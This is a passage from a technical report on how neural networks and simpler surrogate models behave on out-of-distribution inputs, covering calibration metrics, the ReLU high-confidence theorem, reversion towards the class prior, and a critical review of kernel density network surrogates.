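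For a full predictive distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does a similar job:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|M-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|M-M'|$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the typical distance from the forecast to the truth. The second gives credit for spread. For a very wide bell-shaped forecast the credit is only about 70% of the first term, so a forecast that widens without limit gets an ever worse score. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is the ordinary absolute error, which allows a direct comparison with a network that gives no uncertainty at all.

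Log loss also applies to densities, and Jung explains how differently it and CRPS treat narrow forecasts that are slightly off. Suppose the true value is 11 and two bell-shaped forecasts are centred on 10, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 5. The narrow forecast has a log loss of about 48.6 and a CRPS of about 0.94, while the wide one has a log loss of about 2.5 and a CRPS of about 1.25. Lower is better for both scores, so log loss favours the wide forecast and CRPS favours the narrow one. Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true distribution. But they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and far from the training data all the candidates are imperfect. If a surrogate's claimed advantage appears under log loss and vanishes under CRPS, the surrogate probably avoids extreme overconfidence without being closer to the truth.

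### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Inputs it needs | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does confidence match accuracy? | ECE, rankECE or V-ECE | Labelled shift | An uninformative model can score almost perfectly, and binned ECE is too high on small samples |
| Which model gives the better class probabilities overall? | Log loss or Brier score | Labelled shift | A few extreme mistakes can dominate log loss, and the Brier score hardly registers them |
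| Is a worse score due to badly stated probabilities or to lost information? | Calibration and refinement parts | Labelled shift | The split is as hard to estimate as ECE |
| How confident is the model on average? | MMC | Any OOD inputs, with in-distribution inputs for comparison | It contains no target |
| How far is confidence from the class prior? | OCE | Unlabelled OOD inputs | The target is a convention, and OCE ignores which class is on top |
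| Can a threshold on confidence separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones? | AUROC, FPR@95 | In-distribution and OOD inputs | Only the order of the scores counts, so probabilities can be far too high |
| Do intervals contain the truth as often as they should? | Coverage | OOD inputs with measured outcomes | Endless intervals pass, and averages hide failures on subgroups |
| How precise are the intervals? | Average width | Any OOD inputs | Meaningless without coverage |
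| Which intervals are better overall? | Interval score | OOD inputs with measured outcomes | It judges one coverage level at a time |
| Which predictive distribution is better overall? | CRPS | OOD inputs with measured outcomes | It is lenient towards narrow forecasts that miss slightly |

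## How networks and simple models behave far from their training data

The usual argument for a surrogate starts from the claim that the source network is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If the network already has low confidence on such inputs, a surrogate has little to improve. A theorem supports the claim for a large class of networks, but experiments partly contradict it. In many networks, predictions move towards the class prior as inputs become more unusual.

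### Why a ReLU network becomes certain

The theorem comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf. It covers classifiers made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling.

For any input, each ReLU unit is either on (passing its value along) or off (giving zero). As long as no unit switches, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and so does the network as a whole. The logits are then an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$, for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, and each region has its own $V$ and $a$. A finite network has finitely many such patterns, and so finitely many regions.

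Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves the point $\alpha x$ away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a region containing two points also contains the line segment between them. The moving point therefore can't leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

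$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. The first term is then positive and grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second stays fixed, so class $k$ pulls away from every other class without limit. Its softmax probability is

$$q_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} \exp\bigl(-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x - (a_k - a_l)\bigr)}$$

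and every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the gap between "cat" and each of the others equals $\alpha$. The confidence is 23% at $\alpha = 1$, 94% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.96% at $\alpha = 10$.

The proof's one condition on the network is that no two classes have identical rows in $V$ in any region. Otherwise two classes could stay tied at any distance, and the confidence might stop at 50%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf consider this condition very weak, since ordinary training would hardly ever produce identical rows. The result holds for "almost any" direction, except the rare ones in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. Raising the temperature doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. A temperature of 2 halves every gap, so the network reaches roughly the same confidence at twice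 the distance.

### What the theorem means for images

"Far away" in the theorem means multiplying the input by a large number. Pixel values have a maximum, usually scaled to 1, so a photograph multiplied by 100 is no longer a valid image. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, as the paper acknowledges.

To test how much this matters, they started from images of random noise and searched for the smallest $\alpha$ at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median $\alpha$ was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After they clipped every pixel value to the allowed range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence.

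These images are valid but odd. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values past the maximum, so the images are mostly white with darker specks. They also came from a search, so they are poor evidence about the unfamiliar images an engineer is likely to meet by accident.

Average confidence on other datasets is more relevant. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers, 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs and 82.5% on noise. It was less confident on the unfamiliar images, but still 66 to 73 percentage points above the class prior of 10%. The theorem doesn't explain the 80.0% confidence on house numbers, because those images have the same range of pixel values as the training photographs.

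Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the theorem doesn't cover. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small GELU networks to the function $x^2$ between −3 and 3 and tested them far outside that range. One network returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$. Both values are far below the correct 40,000 but consistent with linear growth in both directions. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew without limit on both sides. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, settled near 20 and 23. These networks predict a number rather than a class, but logits that grew this way would usually drive a classifier's confidence towards 1.

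### Drift towards the best constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern. As inputs became more unusual, predictions tended to approach what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single output for a network that has to ignore its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

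The constant prediction that minimizes training loss depends on the loss function. For a classifier trained with log loss, it is the class prior, and with squared error it is the average training label. For a network that predicts both a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels. If networks reliably reverted all the way to this constant far from their training data, a network trained on ten equally common animal classes would assign 10% to each class when shown an image of a house number, and it would not need a surrogate.

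Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets and tested each under at least one shift:

- CIFAR-10, tested on artificially corrupted images
- 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tested on sketches and artistic renditions
- Product photographs of household and office objects, tested on clip art and other styles
- Two collections of photographs, one of living things and one of objects, in which the test images show different subclasses of the same classes
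- Skin-lesion images, tested on patients from other countries
- Photographs of faces labelled with age, tested with blur
- Amazon reviews, tested on other users' reviews

They scored the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the constant, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence or, for squared-error models, the squared difference. This distance generally fell as the score rose, for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

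Kang and colleagues point out that a test set made up entirely of one familiar kind of training image would get a high score, because it would be easy to tell from the training data, even if the network handled it well. The Amazon result needs particular care because, to amplify the shift, they kept only the shifted reviews that a model had classified wrongly, and models tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong.

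In networks that predict a variance, the predicted variance rose towards the larger variance of the constant solution as the inputs became more unusual. This is evidence against the explanation that outputs simply shrink towards zero, which would also flatten a softmax.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that, in a trained network, each layer's weights strongly amplify only a few directions, and the features of ordinary inputs mostly lie along them. The features of unusual inputs lie along these directions less, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving mostly the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and computed the output from the biases alone, the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

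The paper also analyses a simplified case mathematically, with two classes and inputs of length at most 1. In very deep and wide networks, training leads to weights that preserve little more than one direction per layer, so features with little component along that direction shrink. The result for the biases is weaker. The final bias depends on the labels of the training points nearest the decision boundary, so it approximates the constant solution only if those labels have about the same mix as the whole training set.

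The pattern has exceptions. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with an adversarial attack, which searches for small pixel changes that make the network fail. Predictions on these digits were further from the constant than on normal ones, and the features were larger instead of smaller, perhaps because the attack finds changes that line up with the weights. The other exception involved no attack. A network that estimated age from faces reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but impulse noise (isolated corrupted pixels) pushed its predictions away from the constant and towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A house number included by accident could have a similar effect if its strokes resembled whiskers.

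Even when a network's predictions revert towards the class prior, they can still be miscalibrated. Suppose blur lowers a perfectly calibrated network's accuracy from 95% to 50% and its confidence from 95% to 80%. Its predictions have moved towards the class prior, but it is now overconfident by 30 percentage points.

### How both results can hold

The theorem makes an input longer without changing its direction. In the experiments on reversion, the inputs mostly change direction while staying about as long as before. A toy model with two classes shows both effects. Let the gap between the two logits be

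$$\text{gap} = 4 \times \text{length} \times \text{alignment}$$

where alignment measures how well the input matches the features that the network uses. An ordinary photograph with length 1 and alignment 1 has a gap of 4, which gives 98% confidence. A house number with length 1 and alignment 0.1 has a gap of 0.4 and gets 60%. That is reversion. Multiplying the house number by 10 brings the confidence back to 98%, and multiplying it by 30 takes it to 99.9994%, as in the theorem.

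Limits on pixel values mostly rule out the second effect for images, but it can still occur with tables of measurements. For example, if someone enters animals' weights in grams when the network expects kilograms, that input is 1,000 times too large. Engineers working with such data therefore have more reason to worry about the theorem.

Rocha and colleagues also conclude that both results are correct in their own settings, partly because softmax outputs can't diverge. This doesn't resolve the conflict for classifiers, because in the theorem the logits diverge while the probability approaches 1 without exceeding it.

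Another of their reasons, normalisation, is more relevant. Layer normalisation rescales activations to a standard spread, so an input of very large magnitude no longer produces very large activations, and the logits are no longer piecewise affine. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks that predict a number. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output after training stays bounded however far the input is from the training data. Without any, it grows without limit for some training sets.

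A network with bounded logits can still be very confident, since a gap of 10 between the logits of two classes allows a confidence of up to 99.995%. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither, so reversion doesn't require normalisation.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Both patterns can appear within a single set of experiments. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, trained ordinary image classifiers as a baseline for their own method. The average confidence of four of these was:

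| Training data | Own test images | Letters, digits or house numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 82.2% (letters) | 11.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 97.0% | 77.9% (digits) | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 84.2% (house numbers) | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 48.3% (house numbers) | 92.2% |

On noise, the digit network's confidence is almost as low as its class prior of about 10%. The CIFAR-100 network is more confident on noise than on its test images, although its class prior is 1%. In similar 2019 experiments by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, average confidence on noise was 46.3% for a digit network and 61.4% for a CIFAR-100 network. The training recipe, architecture and method of generating noise could all contribute to these differences, so an engineer can't safely assume either pattern without measuring it on their own network.

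Larger image classifiers also give mixed results. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, used the softmax confidence of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to separate ImageNet photographs from seven OOD sets. On six of them the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88, so the network was usually less confident on the OOD images, as reversion would predict. On the seventh, ImageNet-O, it was 0.29, meaning that a random ImageNet-O image got higher confidence than a random ImageNet photograph about 71% of the time. This is partly because ImageNet-O was built from images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. The result therefore shows that reversion can fail on natural images, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

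Some newer models look better calibrated under labelled shift mainly because they start out underconfident, rather than because they become more cautious. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image models on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Three of them, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, date from 2021 and 2022 and were underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of these three models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

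Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both older and newer networks. The newer ones were underconfident before the shift, so this brought them closer to calibration. A surrogate that is better calibrated than an older network under blur might therefore not be better calibrated than a newer one. The rise in relative confidence is consistent with reversion if confidence falls under shift but accuracy falls faster.

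The evidence on language models is less direct, because their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, which can't be multiplied by $\alpha$, and their layers normally include normalisation. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did find a counterpart to reversion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to familiar questions spread evenly over A to D and the answers to unfamiliar ones split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions approached half B and half C. The model therefore fell back to the distribution of answers for unfamiliar fine-tuning questions rather than the distribution over all its fine-tuning data.

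Other studies of language models point towards overconfidence:

- *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 100% on established results to 17% on OOD tasks, while the average entropy of its token predictions barely changed (0.091 and 0.102 nats). Every reported accuracy is close to a multiple of one sixth, so the number of questions may have been tiny.
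- *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Hard tasks need not be far from the training data, however.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis. For the 87 that remained after checks, it gave an average of 61.7% and resolved 10.3%. The model had listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems it had overrated.

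The last of the three concerns a model's stated forecast of its own success, which can behave quite differently from its output probabilities. None of the three tests reversion directly, which would require tracking a current model's output probabilities as inputs move steadily away from its training data.

### Simple models are not cautious by default

A simpler model is not necessarily less confident far from its training data. Logistic regression with two classes, for example, computes a score $s$ that is linear in the input and gives the first class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Suppose the score is 2 at the edge of the training data and grows in proportion to distance from the origin. The confidence is then 0.88 at the edge, 0.98 at twice the distance and 0.99995 at five times the distance.

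This is the single-region case of the ReLU theorem. Far enough out along any line, a ReLU network is itself a logistic model, or the multiclass version of one. A logistic surrogate will therefore have the same problem as the network, and the problem may start closer to the data. A smaller ReLU network will have it too, because the theorem applies to networks of any size.

Decision trees fail differently, because their confidence eventually stops changing as an input moves further from the training data. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an animal weighs more than 4 kg, and ends in a leaf that stores the share of each class among the training examples that reached it. The outermost leaves have no outer boundary, so if 97 of the 100 training animals in the heaviest leaf were dogs, the tree gives "dog, 97%" for an animal of 10 kg and also for one of 5,000 kg. In a tree distilled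 from a network, the leaf would instead store something like the network's average output for the transfer inputs that reached it, and the tree would give that same output for both animals.

A model is sometimes right to become more confident far from its training data. A logistic model that separates cats from dogs by weight should be nearly certain that a 60 kg animal is a dog, even if no training animal weighed more than 30 kg, because the trend in the data continues beyond that range. Rocha and colleagues make the same point about regression. A ReLU network trained on data from both sides of zero can extrapolate $|x|$ essentially without error, because $|x|$ is also piecewise linear. But either model would extrapolate in the same way if the trend did not continue.

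Some simple models become less confident far from their training data. A kernel density surrogate's predictions can return to the class prior there, and the variance of a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel grows. Both behaviours come from a built-in measure of distance, which logistic regression and decision trees lack.

### Where a gain can come from

A surrogate that matched its source network everywhere would inherit its errors everywhere, so any improvement must come from inputs on which the two models disagree. For a score that averages over inputs, such as log loss or the Brier score, the improvement on a given OOD distribution is

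$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(s,y)] = \Pr(s \neq t)\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,y) - \ell(s,y) \mid s \neq t]$$

where $t$ and $s$ are the network's and the surrogate's predictions for the same input and $\ell$ is the loss. If the two differ on 20% of blurred photographs and the surrogate's log loss is 0.1 lower overall, it must be 0.5 lower on average within that 20%.

Distillation constrains the surrogate only on the transfer set, and even a perfect fit there doesn't determine how the surrogate and the network differ elsewhere. Ziomek and colleagues prove that some networks, even with layer normalisation, can reach the lowest possible training loss and still give arbitrarily large outputs away from the training data. To guarantee bounded outputs, they also assume a particular way of initialising and training the network.

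So the surrogate's behaviour on a house number depends on the functions it can represent, how it measures distance and which of several equally good fits training produces. It can also depend on information that doesn't come from the network's outputs, such as the positions of the training points or their true labels. Suppose a logistic model, a tree and a kernel density model all match the network closely on animal photographs. On an input far outside the data, their confidence might be 99.99%, 97% and 10% respectively. Because all three copied the same outputs, the network can't explain the third model's lower confidence.

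If a kernel surrogate is better calibrated on house numbers, a kernel model fitted directly to the labels might be too. Only a comparison between the two models can show what the network contributed. The network may well have contributed something, such as better accuracy on ordinary photographs or features in which distances are more meaningful.

Disagreement can also do harm. With the blurred animals earlier, falling back to the class prior discarded useful information. An engineer could make a surrogate cautious about house numbers by adding some to the transfer set with the class prior as their target. The caution would then come from the added examples, and the engineer could train the source network on them too.

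The possible gain also depends on how confident the source network already is on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, a surrogate that gave every class 10% on noise would be only one point less confident, on average, than the digit network. A surrogate that gave every class the 1% prior would be 91 points less confident than the CIFAR-100 network.

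## Surrogates that replace a network's regions with density kernels

A surrogate needs some measure of distance from the training data to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and Dey and colleagues derive this measure from the source network. Their paper is the most direct test of this report's question because it evaluates a surrogate and its network on the same OOD inputs and explicitly aims for good calibration on them. They turn a ReLU network into a kernel density network (KDN), and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) into a kernel density forest (KDF). The work dates from 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2025. An earlier draft used less accurate image networks and included a theorem, since dropped, that the estimated densities converge to the true ones as training data accumulate.

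### From regions to Gaussians

Dey and colleagues keep the flat-sided regions into which a ReLU network divides its inputs, but discard the affine functions, which make the network's confidence grow far from the data. They drop every region that contains no training points and fit a Gaussian in each of the others, because its density shrinks quickly away from its centre.

To classify a new input, the method first looks for the nearest of these regions. Here "near" means that the network processes the two inputs in a similar way. Take one unit from each layer and call the sequence an activation path. Two inputs share a path if every unit on it is in the same state, on or off, for both of them. The similarity $K$ is the fraction of all paths that they share, and the distance is

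$$d(x, x') = 1 - K(x, x')$$

A network with four layers of 1,000 units has $10^{12}$ paths, but the fraction of shared paths can be computed without listing them. It is the product of the fractions of matching units in each layer. If two photographs match on 90% of the units in the first layer of a two-layer network and 80% in the second, $K$ is 0.72 and the distance is 0.28. For a forest, $K$ is the fraction of trees in which both inputs end up in the same leaf.

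A product like this could shrink almost to zero in a deep network. Over ten layers, $K$ is 0.35 if two inputs match on 90% of the units in each layer, and 0.001 if they match on 50%. Dey and colleagues checked for this on a two-dimensional toy problem and on Fashion-MNIST. Similarity fell steadily with depth in networks with random weights, but in trained networks it stayed fairly high for pairs of inputs from the same class.

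Path distance doesn't distinguish between two points in the same region, and it stops growing once an input moving outwards enters its last region. The Gaussian fixes both problems because it uses straight-line distance. It is centred on the average of the region's training points, and its width in each dimension comes from their variance plus a small amount, $\lambda$, that keeps the width above zero.

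The estimated density of class $y$ at input $x$ is then

$$\tilde f_y(x) = \frac{n_{ry}}{n_y}\, G_r(x)$$

where $r$ is the nearest region, $G_r$ its Gaussian, $n_{ry}$ the number of training points of class $y$ in it, and $n_y$ the number of training points of class $y$ overall. Only the nearest Gaussian counts, which makes this different from the usual kernel density estimate, a sum over many kernels.

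Large networks typically put every training point in a separate region. The raw counts would then be 1 for one class and 0 for all the others, and every prediction near the data would be close to certain. So the method also counts training points in other regions, giving more weight to those that the network processes more like the input. Each point has weight $K^{\gamma \log n}$, where $K$ is its similarity to the input, $n$ is the number of training points, and $\gamma$ is tuned on held-out data. With 10,000 training points and $\gamma = 1$, a point with similarity 0.9 counts as 0.38 of a point and one with similarity 0.5 as 0.002.

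The votes are the true labels. KDN is not fitted to the network's output probabilities, so it is a surrogate but not a distilled student, and it can disagree with the network even on ordinary photographs. The engineer still has to run the network, because its activations determine the nearest region for each new input.

### The constant that produces the caution

None of this makes the surrogate cautious yet. Dey and colleagues add a constant to every class's density and then apply Bayes' rule:

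$$\hat g_y(x) = \frac{\bigl(a_y G + c\bigr) P(y)}{\sum_k \bigl(a_k G + c\bigr) P(k)}, \qquad c = \frac{b}{\log n}$$

with $a_y$ short for $n_{ry}/n_y$, $G$ for the value of the nearest Gaussian at $x$, and $b$ a setting that the engineer chooses.

Far from the data, $G$ goes to zero, so each bracket goes to $c$ and the constants cancel, leaving $P(y)$. This is essentially the whole proof of the paper's main guarantee, that the prediction tends to the class prior as the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point goes to infinity, provided the Gaussians' widths are bounded and nonzero.

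If $c$ is zero, $G$ cancels instead. All the classes share one Gaussian, so its decay lowers every density by the same factor and leaves the probabilities where they were. Suppose the nearest region holds 9% of class A's training points and 1% of class B's, and the two classes are equally common. The probability of A is then:

| Value of the Gaussian at the input | Without the constant | With $c = 0.001$ |
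|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without the constant, the probability stays at 0.90 however far away the input is. (Eventually the computer rounds the Gaussian to zero and the formula becomes 0/0.)

Rearranging the formula makes the role of the constant plainer still:

$$\hat g_y(x) = w\, s_y + (1 - w)\, P(y), \qquad w = \frac{AG}{AG + c}$$

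Here $s_y$ is the probability of class $y$ from the vote alone, and $A = \sum_k a_k P(k)$. The surrogate's prediction is a weighted average of the vote and the class prior, and the weight on the vote falls with distance. In the example $A$ is 0.05, so at a Gaussian value of 0.01 the weight on the vote is one third, and the prediction is $\tfrac13 \times 0.90 + \tfrac23 \times 0.50 = 0.63$. An engineer could replace $s_y$ with the source network's own softmax probabilities and get the same limit far from the data.

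### Simulations and tables of measurements

Dey and colleagues began with six artificial two-class problems, including interlocking spirals and concentric circles. They drew 10,000 training points for each, half from each class. Because they had designed the problems, they could compare each model's probabilities with the true ones. KDN and KDF were about as accurate as the models they came from, and their probabilities were closer to the truth inside the region covered by the training data. Outside it, their average confidence fell towards 0.5, the class prior. The surrogates did better when they found the nearest region by shared paths (or shared leaves) rather than straight-line distance, and they still did better this way as the number of dimensions in one problem increased.

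The larger test used 45 real datasets of numerical measurements from a public collection called OpenML-CC18. For each, Dey and colleagues scaled the training data so that the farthest point lay at distance 1 from the origin. Their OOD inputs were random points on spheres with radii from 1 to 5. They scored every method by its relative improvement over the source model,

$$\frac{E_{\text{source}} - E_{\text{method}}}{E_{\text{source}}}$$

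with $E$ standing for classification error, ECE or OCE. Cutting an OCE of 0.4 to 0.1, for example, is an improvement of 0.75.

On the median dataset, both surrogates roughly matched or beat their source models on accuracy. They had lower ECE than the source models on ordinary data, but isotonic and sigmoid regression, two standard ways of remapping a model's probabilities after training, did about as well there. On the spheres, the surrogates greatly improved OCE, while the remapping methods didn't help.

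I read the sphere results more as a check that the implementation works than as evidence about realistic OOD inputs. The test uses points ever farther from the origin, the setting of the ReLU theorem, where the network is at its worst and the surrogate's limit is guaranteed. A model that ignored its input and always gave the class prior would score an improvement of 1, the maximum. The test does resemble one real accident, the weight entered in grams when the network expects kilograms. It is less informative about, for example, measurements from a hospital with different patients, which would mostly lie within the usual range. Dey and colleagues also did not compare the surrogate with any method designed for OOD inputs, because they considered the available ones specific to images.

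### Image classifiers

The guarantee does less to ensure good results on the image tests, because it applies to distances between features, and the features of a house number may not lie far from those of a cat. Dey and colleagues started with a vision transformer, a large image network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a collection of house-number images. They fitted KDN only to the last fully connected layers. The surrogate therefore works from the network's learned features, which come partly from ImageNet, a dataset that covers far more than the ten kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10.

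The rivals included outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about an extra set of unusual images, and ACET, which trains it to be unsure about difficult noise images. The table gives the OCE of each, where lower is better:

| Training set | OOD inputs | Source network | KDN | Outlier exposure | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
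| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

KDN had a lower OCE than its source network in all nine comparisons. ACET did better than KDN on noise for two of the three training sets, and outlier exposure tied with KDN in one comparison.

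The most striking row, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, is also the least reliable. An earlier draft of the paper used a different image network, which classified only 77.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 98.06% for the published version's vision transformer. Yet both versions report the same OCE for house numbers, to two decimals and with the same error bars, for the source network, KDN and all five rivals they share. The figures for CIFAR-100 and noise changed a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the house-number row was left over from the older network. Across the other eight comparisons, the average OCE is 0.30 for the source networks and 0.10 for KDN, which is still a large improvement.

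Feature quality seems to matter a lot. In another draft, which used a network with 83.7% accuracy, KDN lowered the OCE on house numbers only from 0.73 to 0.52, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.43. On noise, KDN reached 0.00. So a surrogate built from a weaker network may have low confidence on noise but still average more than 60% confidence on house numbers.

For the CIFAR-10 surrogate, an OCE of 0.12 on CIFAR-100 photographs means an average confidence of 22%. The surrogate could still be making some very confident mistakes, since the average would be the same if it gave 13% of the photographs 100% confidence and the rest 10%.

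The improvement costs some accuracy:

| Training set | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: KDN | ECE: network | ECE: KDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.06% | 97.45% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.72% | 85.46% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| SVHN | 93.52% | 92.84% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate makes 61 more mistakes per 10,000 images than the network's 194, an increase of 31%. Engineers can avoid this loss by taking the prediction from the network and only the confidence from the surrogate, but when the two disagree, that confidence is for a different prediction. On CIFAR-100, where the network had the most room to improve, sigmoid regression also reached an ECE of 0.02 and kept the accuracy at 86.61%.

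KDN's wrong predictions on ordinary test images were also less confident than the networks'. Their average confidence was 0.65 on CIFAR-10 (versus 0.76 for the network), 0.41 on CIFAR-100 (versus 0.46) and 0.63 on SVHN (versus 0.82). These averages cover different images because each model misclassified a different set.

The methods rank differently on detecting out-of-distribution images than on calibration. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, isotonic regression distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images about as well as KDN did (AUROC 0.96 against 0.95), though its OCE was worse (0.47 against 0.12). Outlier exposure detected images of house numbers better than KDN did (AUROC 0.99 against 0.97). An engineer who only wants to flag unusual images has less reason to build the surrogate.

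### What a low OCE proves here

OCE is lowest when a model predicts the class prior on OOD inputs, and the added constant is there to make KDN do so. A model that always predicted the prior would score zero, beating KDN on every row of the OCE table, but it would classify only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. KDN combines a low OCE with 97.45% accuracy and a low ECE, so its features and distance measure must separate most ordinary images from most OOD ones.

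Whether the prior is the right answer is a separate matter, and on labelled shift it usually isn't. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a standard test of this kind, such as blurred or corrupted photographs scored against their labels. Suppose a blurred cat lies far enough from the training data that the vote gets a weight of only 0.2. If the vote gives "cat" 97%, the surrogate's confidence is

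$$0.2 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.274$$

When all classes are equally common, mixing in the prior never changes the top-ranked class. If that class is correct for 70% of such photographs, the surrogate is underconfident by about 43 percentage points.

This could easily go unnoticed in one of the paper's own experiments. Dey and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish grey circles from grey rectangles, then blended circles with rectangles, stretched circles into ellipses, and made the shapes brighter or darker. In all three cases KDN lost confidence as the images moved away from the training data, while the network stayed confident. Dey and colleagues count this in KDN's favour. Lower confidence is reasonable for an even blend of a circle and a rectangle, but a brighter circle is still a circle. If the network classifies brighter circles correctly every time,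 near-total confidence is right, and a surrogate at 50% is underconfident by 50 points. The paper reports only confidence for this experiment, so we can't tell which model was better calibrated.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the elaborate part of the method. Dey and colleagues consider the objection that a detector could do the same job by switching to the class prior whenever it flags an input. They answer that such a system would have no reason to be calibrated on ordinary inputs, and that it would jump to the prior, whereas KDN moves there gradually. The first point matters little in these image tests, since two of the three networks already had an ECE of 0.01 and sigmoid regression fixed the third. The second no longer applies if the weighted average above uses the network's own probabilities instead of the vote. That hybrid would keep the network's accuracy when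 classes are equally common. Comparing it with KDN would show what the vote adds, but Dey and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

All of these results come from the group that designed the method. The code is public, so others should be able to repeat the image tests, especially those in the house-number row.

### Settings and cost

The guarantee holds for any positive constant, but the constant determines how far an input must be from the training data for the guarantee to take effect. The appendix lists $b$ as $\exp(-10^{-7})$, which is practically 1, so with 10,000 training points $c$ is about 0.11. The paper doesn't report results for other values.

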